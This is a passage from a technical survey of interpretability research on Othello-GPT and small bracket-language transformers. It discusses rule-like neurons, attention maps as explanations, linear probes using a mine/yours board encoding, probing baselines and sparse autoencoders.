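Two members of the group later helped automate the search. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to yes-or-no questions, at most four in a row, about the state of each square, the latest move and the squares that had just flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in high activation can be read as a rule, such as "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

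In layer 5, one of the layers where the method worked best, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%). Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, which suggests that these neurons respond to combinations of facts.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with their decision trees, a whole layer at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons, or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The replacement test is better evidence than the single-neuron tests because the network had to use the rules' outputs in place of the neurons'. They left out layer 7 because simple rules did not describe it well.

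Their more detailed experiment used two patterns that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points in the first set and 3.1 in the second, so the neurons mattered about twice as much for the pattern they supposedly detect. The paper's headline figure of a five- to tenfold difference comes from stricter measures. For example, outside the central sixteen squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first set and 0.76% of the second.

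Even by those figures, the move usually survived. Singh and colleagues conclude that their trees miss other mechanisms and acknowledge that a tree fitted to one neuron can't capture what groups of neurons or attention heads do together.

A neuron may also look irregular because it contributes to several rules at once. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to separate these rules in a six-layer model of Othello on a six-by-six board. Zhang replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layer's output using only a few of its own 8,192 units at a time, and fitted trees to the transcoder's units. In the first layer, the trees for 58.1% of the analysed units had F1 scores above 0.99. The share fell to 16.7% in the second layer and 1.8% in the last.

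This seems to conflict with Singh's finding that rule-like neurons are concentrated late in the network, but Zhang's trees could use about 700 questions, many of them about the history of moves, which is what early layers mainly represent. One first-layer unit, for example, is active until someone plays on either of two particular squares. Zhang's trees could also be up to ten questions deep, so the higher scores don't come only from separating the mixtures.

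The units also affect predictions. In one position, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer units so that later layers received the signal for a move to square 18 instead of the move actually played, to square 32. The network's probability for the move that would have been legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Zhang ran all six of these experiments on a single game, so they show that a unit can affect a prediction but not how often this happens.

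### The flipping neurons that did not suffice

A bachelor's thesis project tested whether neurons of this kind can account for flipped discs. It started from a promising example, a position in which the network first represented D3 as "mine" in layer 1, and then a single neuron, L1N1411, marked it as flipped and "yours". The neuron's weights suggested a simple rule about captures that run along one diagonal and end at C2.

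The student wrote down a family of such rules, each specifying a square that holds a "yours" disc, a direction, and the number of "mine" discs, from one to six, that a move would flip on the way to that square. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the program worked out which rules applied, left the neurons for those rules unchanged, and fixed all the others at their average values. If the unchanged neurons are responsible for flipping discs, they should still have flipped the right ones.

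They did no better than a baseline in which the student fixed every neuron at its average. They beat it only in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following some rule that the test removed few of them. The student had expected success, checked that the set-up worked for L1N1411, and still allowed for a bug elsewhere in the code. The thesis calls the result mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. (Another part of the project dealt with how attention heads copy colours from earlier moves.)

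This evidence against the local-rules view does seem mild. The rules in the test stated exactly when discs flip and specified the colour of every disc. A neuron that responds more loosely, such as L1N421, might still have counted as following some of them, because it is active when a move to A4 captures down its column. But the test also held fixed every neuron that matched none of the rules in force, including any that add smaller hints or correct the mistakes of others. The experiment therefore counts against the version of the view in which each flip has its own small set of dedicated neurons, but it doesn't rule out that the network works out flips by adding up hundreds of loose hints. That second version is harder to refute, and its supporters have traced only a few of the rules it needs.

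### What eight layers allow

According to one reply to the group's report, the network does apply many local rules, but a transformer probably couldn't do much better. When layer 6 processes the latest move, it can use what earlier positions in the sequence contained after layer 5, but nothing those positions compute in layer 6 or beyond. If the network completes its board in layer 5, the latest move can't use the previous move's completed board until layer 6, when its own board is already complete.

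The network can therefore never update its finished board, and anything it uses from earlier moves must be unfinished. This rules out a separate component that works out all the flips. The flips depend on the current colours, which depend on earlier flips, so the component would need its own past results as input. The network can still use other unfinished results, such as a rough guess that is usually right.

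The argument makes messy neurons a weaker reason to think the network failed to learn something simpler. Even a general rule for capturing along a line would need a separate copy for every place where it might apply, because the network checks all the squares in a single pass. But the argument doesn't prove that the network has to guess. The network could work out one part of the board exactly before starting on the next, although that would leave capacity idle whenever play stays in one region.

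Othello-GPT's remaining errors don't establish whether it applies local rules. The group suggested that rules failing in rare positions could explain why the network makes any illegal moves, when a short conventional program makes none. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves increases as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Local rules could produce this increase, since late positions vary more, but so could any other method that has to fit an ever longer game into eight layers.

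Another reply questions the contrast between rules and algorithms. A program that uses a few nested loops to find legal moves runs a long series of local checks. Those checks would look like unrelated rules if they ran in parallel. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules.

By that standard, the network looks more systematic in its later layers than in its earlier ones. A short description, every combination of square, direction and possible length, generates the patterns that make moves legal. The pattern neurons cover nearly all of these patterns, although the group gives no general description of how the neurons divide them up. Nobody has a comparable description of the rules that assign colours, and the A4 rule does not carry over to other positions, which suggests that there may not be one.

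### Whether the two views conflict

The network can apply local rules and still represent the board. The early rules produce the representation, and the pattern neurons respond to it. Singh and colleagues fitted trees that take the state of the board as input, and the trees worked about as well when the input was the network's own encoding of the board, as read by linear probes. When the researchers erased the directions that those probes use in layer 5 and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. So the network does not seem to keep a second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

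Local rules also help to explain why the edits by Li and colleagues worked on boards that legal play cannot reach. A neuron that checks a single line would respond the same way whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a legal game, so the edits should work if pattern neurons read an encoded board.

The disagreement is over how much the network has learned beyond the current position. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* accepts that the board encoding is causal, but compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, a system of circles moving on circles that predicted the planets' positions without a simple account of their motion. The essay doubts that such a model is abstract, since it could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Taken literally, that test is unfair, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not take such a game as input whatever it had learned.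 But the objection holds for the A4 rule, which doesn't transfer even to other positions on the same board.

The evidence from individual neurons therefore counts against Andrew Ng's claim that the network discovered the rules of the game, at least if that means one general rule for how discs flip. It does little to weaken the claim that the network computes a board and uses it. The general-rule and local-rule accounts predict different kinds of error. A program that applies the rules exactly gets the same board from every move order that leads to it, but loose rules about which squares were already occupied when a disc was placed could make different mistakes for different orders.

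## The dispute over what attention maps explain

Most of the evidence on Othello-GPT comes from probes, interventions and studies of single neurons, but the best-known pictures of a transformer are its attention maps. They seem a natural place to look for a learned board, because information can pass from one move to another only through attention. Researchers have argued since 2019 about what these maps explain, at first in networks that classify text and later in work on board games and strings of brackets.

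### Reading structure from the weights

The case for reading attention maps is that they contain the actual weights a head uses to average the values from the moves so far. Obtaining them doesn't require training a probe, so they can't reflect something the probe learned. The head copies nothing from a move whose weight is zero, but may have copied something from one whose weight is large.

After the first layer, though, the vector at each move contains information from earlier moves. A method called attention rollout accounts for this by multiplying the maps of successive layers to estimate how much of each original token reaches each position. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that the method assumes attention weights are the proportions in which the network mixes tokens.

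Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, attempt something more ambitious. From the attention weights for a single game, they try to recover a graph of which moves made which later moves possible. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on some independent noise. If $G_{ij}$ is the direct effect of variable $j$ on variable $i$, and $U$ is the noise, then

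$$X = GX + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}U.$$

The inverse adds up the effects of one variable on another along every route, including those through other variables. An attention layer has the same form, $Z = AV$, where $V$ holds the values and $Z$ the outputs. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat the values as the noise, the outputs as the variables, and the rescaled attention matrix $A$ as the inverse. Both matrices are triangular because no move can affect an earlier one. They analyze each head in the last layer this way.

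1. Divide each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry, the weight that a move gives to itself. If the weights at move 4 are 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, the row becomes about 7.3, 1, 7.3 and 1.
2. Multiply the rescaled matrix by its own transpose, and treat the result as the covariances between moves.
3. Draw a graph that links every pair of moves. Remove a link if the two moves are uncorrelated, either outright or after holding some set of other moves fixed. The test uses a significance threshold of 0.01.
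4. Give the remaining links a direction where the order of play and the pattern of removed links determine one.
5. Compute a confidence score, $R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}}$, where the two terms are the entropies of the p-values for independent and dependent pairs. Tests on independent moves should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (high entropy), and tests on dependent moves should give values bunched near 0 (low entropy).

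Their worked example is a four-move opening. Black's first move flips a disc. White's reply flips a different disc and doesn't depend on Black's move. Black's second move depends on the disc that Black flipped first, and White's second move depends on both players' first moves. The graph recovered from the attention weights has exactly these links.

For the main test, Rohekar and colleagues ran the championship model on 1,000 games of random legal moves, which look quite unlike the expert games in its training set. Its predicted move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. They concentrated on positions after 10 to 30 moves, because the network might have memorised openings. The share of legal predictions increased with $R$. For games cut off after 15 to 22 moves, $R$ was significantly higher when the network predicted a legal move than when it predicted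 an illegal one. The share of legal predictions also increased with $R$ in the chess model that Toshniwal's team had trained on about 2.9 million games.

The raw weights did much worse. When the score used only pairwise correlations, without holding other moves fixed, the difference was significant only at a length of 20 moves. This fits the mathematics, since a single weight mixes direct and indirect influence. Someone who looked only for bright cells in the map would miss most of what the method finds.

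Rohekar and colleagues also removed heads from the last layer while the network ran. Removing the lowest-scoring heads harmed legal play less than removing the highest-scoring ones, so the heads with clearer structure seem to matter more.

The score measures how cleanly the p-values separate, however, and not whether the graph is right. The paper compares graphs with the rules of the game only in its worked examples. Attention could become more orderly in positions that the network handles well for some other reason, and $R$ would still go along with legal moves. The nodes of the graph are also moves, so even a correct graph would not show the position on the board. (The paper describes earlier Othello probes as reading the board from attention matrices, but those probes read the residual stream.)

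### The exchange of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice, then common in language research, of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights and presenting them as the reason for a prediction. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer classifies the average.

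In their first experiment, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word and the change in the output after deleting it. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.37. For posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, both figures rose to about 0.65.

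In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors and the final layer fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted the word "waste". An alternative map highlighted "was", yet the network's output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did alter the prediction in some tasks, such as detecting diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

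Jain and Wallace attribute the low agreement to the recurrent network, which mixes the words before they reach the attention layer. The vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so a weight on that position may not be a weight on that word. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer. They acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletions provide a true answer to compare against, and that the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

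In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) mainly object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text separately. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number, so it would have been surprising if they had found no alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an attention map can be one explanation among several without being false.

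They first trained networks whose attention was fixed at equal weights. This hardly lowered performance on two sets of news texts, so they dropped both, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. Next they trained eight networks from different random starting points to measure how much attention maps vary from the starting point alone. The maps already varied a good deal for texts about patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative maps that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable.

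They then trained a complete adversarial network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. They used the attention weights from both networks to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Texts | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
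|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial networks that performed as well as the original with very different attention maps, although these maps could not differ as much as those from the separate searches. The original weights were good guides on all four tasks, but the adversarial networks' weights were poor guides on three.

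Ordinary training therefore does lead attention to useful words, but this doesn't show that the LSTM made its prediction because of those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from an attention map. They consider the maps acceptable as plausible explanations, which needn't describe the actual computation.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that this debate mostly concerned LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has 64 heads across eight layers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides also relied mainly on experiments. A mathematical result about transformers came in 2024.

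### Perfect prediction from a flat map

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, which are made up of correctly nested strings of brackets, so that [()] is valid and ([)] is not. The strings they used had several types of bracket. To know which closing bracket may come next, a network needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. One might expect its attention to concentrate on that bracket, and some earlier studies had found such "stack-like" maps.

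Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer needs a different property, which they call balance. A closed pair of brackets does not affect what may follow, so the contributions of its two brackets to the attention output must cancel. If they left even a small remainder, inserting the same pair thousands of times would add up the remainders until they outweighed the contribution of the bracket that is still open. The network would then get the next bracket wrong, although the inserted pairs did not change the right answer.

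In terms of the query-key part, the condition is

$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q\,(e_j - e_{j'}) = 0.$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's vectors for the two halves of a pair, and $e_j$ and $e_{j'}$ are its vectors for any two closing brackets that might attend to them. The condition requires the difference between the two halves' attention scores to be the same for every attending closing bracket. The ratio of their attention weights is then constant, so the two contributions can cancel if the value vectors point in opposite directions and have the right lengths. The condition does not require a large weight on the bracket that is still open.

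Equal weights everywhere satisfy the condition, because all the scores are zero. Take the unfinished string `([]`, preceded by a start token. In the first layer, opening brackets have the value +1 and closing brackets −1. The start token supplies a fixed quantity that lets the network correct for the string's length, so an equal-weight average gives the number of open brackets, here one. The first layer's MLP then labels each bracket with its type and depth. In the second layer, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, positive for an opening bracket and negative for the one that closes it. The two square brackets cancel and the round one remains, so the next closing bracket must be round. Every weight in the last row of both attention maps is 0.25, and the values alone distinguish the brackets.

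The example also shows a weakness in Rohekar and colleagues' method. If all the attention weights are equal, the rescaled matrix has ones on and below the diagonal, and solving for $G$ gives a chain in which each token depends only on the one before it. The graph would be the same for every string, however its brackets were nested, even though the network predicts all of them correctly. A graph derived from attention weights alone can therefore miss the structure that a network uses, even if it recovers structure in Othello.

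The proof needs strong assumptions. The first layer's output for a bracket must depend only on the bracket's type and depth. The network must minimise squared error on strings of every length, and the normalisation step after attention must keep only a vector's direction, however short the vector is. For balance to be necessary, every bracket must also contribute something after that step. For balance to be sufficient, the first layer's vectors must be linearly independent, and the second attention layer must be followed by a six-layer MLP instead of the usual two-layer one. A second theorem, for training on strings of limited length, allows a small remainder whose maximum size shrinks as the strings get longer.

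These claims concern which networks are possible, so Wen and colleagues also trained some. Their two-layer models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not develop stack-like attention maps. They compared the maps of 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random numbers. Fixing the first layer in the form the theorem assumes reduced the difference to 0.24 for one choice of vectors, so a more constrained design can produce consistent maps.

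Clear attention patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and some of its heads attended neatly to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require this, because the residual stream already contains the token at each position.

### Sharp maps that the network depends on

Newer work shows that a readable attention map can also be accurate. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained models with two layers and one head on harder strings, with 20 to 40 types of bracket. In the second layer, closing brackets gave between 98% and 99.7% of their attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

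In the same models, probes could also read nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream. Removing the directions the probes used hardly affected accuracy, though further interventions suggested that the attention scores use this information. Here the attention map was a better guide than the probes to what the prediction depended on most directly.

This weakens the impression that stack-like maps are rare, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't rule them out. The main experiments by Wen and colleagues used only two types of bracket, which may explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues also trained four models on a simple grammar task, matching a verb to its subject. All four were more than 99% accurate, but blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in only three.

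Balance may still matter for long inputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small trained transformers into readable programs, says that unbalanced attention can work when nesting is limited but may eventually fail as strings grow. Wen and colleagues had found that less balanced models did worse on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, and that penalising imbalance improved them. They calculated balance from both the attention weights and the values, so they could not have measured it from an attention map alone.

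### Claims a map can support

An attention map shows how a head distributed its attention in one run, and maps from many runs show whether the pattern recurs. For example, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports heads in Othello-GPT that attend to every other move. A weight close to zero also shows that the head passed on very little directly from that position, unless the value vector there was unusually large. The information may still have arrived through another head, or through a move in between.

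A researcher needs the value vectors as well as the attention weights to tell what a head passed on. A head that puts a large weight on f5 may be copying the fact that f5 is occupied, which player moved there, or something that no later layer uses. The contributions from two heavily weighted positions can also cancel, as they do for the bracket pairs, and a researcher can find that out only by multiplying each weight by its value vector and adding the results.

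Showing that a prediction depended on a connection requires changing that connection. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers turned to such experiments in response to the 2019 findings. They can block one connection and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from blocking a random one. They can also flatten a whole head's weights, a test that *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses on bracket models. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the network was using the connection. If accuracy barely changes, the network may not have been using it, but in a network with 64 heads, other heads may have supplied the same information.

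## Does an accurate probe show that the network computed the board?

An attention map contains only numbers that the network computed. A probe adds trained weights of its own, so when it identifies a square correctly, the information may come from the network's computation, the probe's computation, or clues already present in the list of moves. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes had read the board far more accurately than their linear ones. The network might therefore have stored the board in a nonlinear form, or it might have stored something simpler from which the two-layer probe computed the colours. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted the simpler representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the nonlinear one.

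### Ownership instead of colour

Olah was right. Neel Nanda came across the answer while looking at single neurons. One of them seemed to be active on odd-numbered moves if D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves if D1 was black and E2 white. The rule is simpler in terms of ownership, because in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were very accurate, and the directions they used to tell black from white were almost exact opposites. A single linear probe for colour, trained on all moves, has to fit both directions, and they cancel.

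A disc's colour depends on two facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is.

| Player about to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | that player ("mine") | black |
| Black | the opponent ("yours") | white |
| White | that player ("mine") | white |
| White | the opponent ("yours") | black |

This is an exclusive-or: neither fact on its own says anything about the colour. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A linear probe that had only these two facts would choose black whenever $am + bt + c$ is positive, for some fixed numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The two rows with black discs require

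$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding them gives $c > 0$. The two rows with white discs require

$$-a + b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + c < 0,$$

which gives $c < 0$. No choice of numbers satisfies all four.

A probe with a hidden layer avoids this difficulty. Two hidden units per square are enough, because the sum $\text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t)$ equals 2 in both rows with black discs and 0 in both rows with white ones. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' two-layer probes had learned something like this. If so, the probes did part of the computation, but only this small step for each square, and they did not have to compute which discs had flipped.

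Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe on all moves, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and it was almost perfect. The researchers had done the exclusive-or themselves in the labels, but this only required knowing whose turn it was, which is the same for all 64 squares and can't reveal which discs have flipped. Ownership is also more useful for the network to represent than colour, because the network has to predict moves for both players, and the legal moves would stay the same if every disc and the player to move changed colour together.

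The odd-even labels become wrong after a forfeited turn. Cao and colleagues avoid this by replaying each game to determine whose turn it is, and their linear probe still correctly classifies 99.4% of squares after the sixth layer.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* compares the two sets of labels in a separately trained eight-layer network. The table gives the percentage of squares that linear probes classified correctly.

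| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The mine/yours accuracies that Nanda and colleagues report for the original network are within 0.1 points of these at every layer.

The black/white probes, at 75% accuracy, recovered almost no information about colour. Discs occupy about 54% of the squares on average over a 60-move game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 73%.

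Nanda and colleagues traced how the network recognises empty squares, the easier part of the task. They passed each move's embedding through the output-value part of the first layer's attention heads and compared the result with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The heads thus copy information about which squares have been played on to later positions in the move sequence. A probe that only distinguished empty from occupied squares scored 76.8% before the first attention layer and 98.9% straight after it, before any MLP layer had run. The network therefore needs very little computation to identify the empty squares, which make up almost half of the board.

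How impressive the remaining accuracy is depends on the baseline. Nanda and colleagues used two that didn't rely on the trained network. The first, a linear probe on a network with random weights, scored between 34% and 37%. This can't be a fair estimate of how well a probe can do on an untrained network, since always answering "empty" would score higher, and Li and colleagues' linear probes on their untrained network got more than 70% of squares right. The second baseline is more informative, though it ignores the moves of the game being probed. It chose the most common state of each square at each point in the game and scored 61.8%.

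They also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Flips are rare, so they reported F1 scores, which rose from 75% in the earliest layer to 97% in the sixth. This result bears more directly on whether the network computes the effect of a move, since the list of moves doesn't include flips. It also needs a baseline, because discs on some squares flip much more often than on others.

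### How much the moves give away

A better baseline would use the actual moves but leave out the computation in dispute. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) builds such a baseline for several well-known probing studies, including those on Othello.

Garg compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a set of decoders can reach from a chosen set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best possible score from the whole input, and the headroom is the gap between the two. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

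$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple facts, and 1 means it recovers everything they leave out.

Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 random legal games, took eight positions from each, and built three baselines that don't simulate flips. Each baseline after the first uses all the facts from the previous one and adds more.

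| Facts about a square | Floor | Floor on occupied squares only | Headroom recovered by the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its place on the board and the move number | 0.62 | 0.40 | 96% |
| Also whether it was one of the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.47 | 96% |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 0.81 | 0.65 | 92% |

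These figures are for the mine/yours labels. The first floor agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing each square's most common state. The third floor, which comes from guessing the board as if discs never flipped, is much higher, so a probe could get four squares in five right without showing that the network had computed any flips.

The linear probe scored 0.986. Against the third floor, this gives

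$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{0.176}{0.19},$$

or 92% on Garg's unrounded figures. The difference is easier to appreciate on occupied squares. Even if all of the probe's mistakes fell on those, it would still be right about 97% of them, compared with 65% for the floor.

The linear black/white probe scored 0.745, below its floor of 0.80, so $U$ is about −0.30 and the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The negative score doesn't show that the network failed to compute them either, because the same activations contain a nearly perfect board in the other encoding. A low probe score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels or the wrong kind of probe.

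Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached an accuracy of 0.89, which recovered only 45% of the headroom. The best probe from Li and colleagues reached 0.983, which would recover about 91% of the headroom above the same floor. Garg trained on far fewer positions than they did, about 4,700 per square, and therefore treats the Othello probe scores as lower bounds.

A probe might also beat the floor on some squares while missing facts that the floor includes. Garg checked this by giving a linear probe both the placement facts and the network's activations. For mine/yours labels, adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989. For black/white labels, accuracy barely changed (0.768 without the activations and 0.767 with them).

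The method can also count against a claim. Other researchers had trained probes that read a user's age from a language model's activations during a conversation, with an accuracy of 0.98. Garg got the same accuracy from the words of the conversation alone. The conversations were written to reveal the user's age, so the probe can't establish that the model represents its user, though the model may still do so. For Othello's mine/yours encoding, the gap between probe and floor is too large to dismiss in this way.

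Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, show how much the input can reveal about the board in chess. They tested their method after the first layer of a chess model, which contains very little information about the board, and it recovered almost nothing of the position, with an F1 score of 0.01. When they also counted pieces that had not yet left their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so the place in the move list is enough to guess much of the board.

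Garg's third floor describes each square mainly by its own history and includes nothing about the discs around it. Garg notes that a floor with rough rules for flips would be higher. A decoder could apply many rules like the one about the discs below A4 without simulating the game exactly. If those rules reached 95%, the linear probe would recover 72% of the headroom instead of 92%. The network would have done the same work, but loose rules could explain more of it. A floor can therefore help to show whether the network computed something beyond the facts in the floor, but not how the network computed it.

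### One position, two moves

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of flips more directly. They took 1,000 positions in which the next move flipped exactly one disc, and replaced that move with another legal move by the same player that did not flip the disc. Neither the new disc nor any disc it flipped lay on a line through the original disc's square. The two lists of moves were therefore identical except for the last move, and both had the same record of who had played on that square.

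The probe used to read the square was a tensor product probe, a more compact relative of the linear probe, from *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). Its score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" differed by 14 on average between the two versions. Because the softmax function exponentiates scores, this difference changes the odds of "mine" against "yours" by a factor of about a million. A reading based only on who had placed the disc would have been the same both times.

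The probe was fitted to many of the same games, so the size of the gap does not show how well the probe generalises. The comparison is still useful because it isolates the effect of a flip, whereas overall accuracy combines results for flipped discs, empty squares, corners and discs that have never been flipped.

### Searching without labels

Probes find only what researchers train them to find. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) makes this complaint about linear probes, which it says mainly detect features useful for classification. It prefers sparse autoencoders, which receive no labels. An autoencoder of this kind approximates each activation vector $x$ as

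$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b,$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, $f_i(x)$ says how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity, so most features stay at zero for any one position. If the network really stores the board square by square, one might hope to find a feature for each state of each square.

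The first results from sparse autoencoders were discouraging. In early 2024 a researcher trained one with 1,024 features on a copy of Othello-GPT and scored each feature by its AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active on a random position where a given fact about the board holds than on one where it doesn't. Of the 192 facts, three for each of the 64 squares, linear probes scored above 0.9 on 180, all but the twelve about the centre squares. The autoencoder had features that scored above 0.9 on only nine, all about whether a square was empty.

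The network was a weak copy of the original. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, and its linear probes misclassified 10% of squares. Changing the layer and the autoencoder's design raised the count from 9 to 33. But another group had already found similar results at layer 6 of the original network, so the copy's weakness does not fully explain the findings.

Readers of the report suggested that the autoencoder might be finding combinations of squares. The penalty on activity encourages this. If two neighbouring discs often belong to the same player, using one feature for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Such a feature would detect either square poorly, since it is inactive whenever only one of the discs is there. Several of these features together could still describe the whole board.

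Karvonen and colleagues tested both possibilities on the original Othello-GPT, using more than 500 autoencoders with up to 8,192 features each. Their first measure, coverage, is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each fact about the board. The second, reconstruction, uses the features jointly. They noted which facts each feature predicted with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, then rebuilt each board in another 1,000 games from the facts attached to the active features. The table gives the best results for Othello.

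| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Single features are mediocre detectors, but together they recover nearly the whole board. Karvonen and colleagues explain this in chess as others had in Othello: many features respond to a configuration of pieces and predict each of its squares precisely. The features they could interpret also tended to be relative to the player about to move, although the autoencoders were trained without mine/yours labels. This is good evidence that the encoding is not an artefact of how Nanda and colleagues trained their probes.

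Reconstruction still needs an answer key to match features to facts, so the method is partly supervised. But the same procedure scored only 0.08 on an untrained network, so the answer key alone could not have supplied the board.

The coverage figure is probably too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the test suite leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 facts, so coverage in Othello can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 was subject to this limit, the average over the 128 included facts was about 0.78, and the 0.52 is not on the same scale as the linear probe's 0.99, which exceeds the limit.

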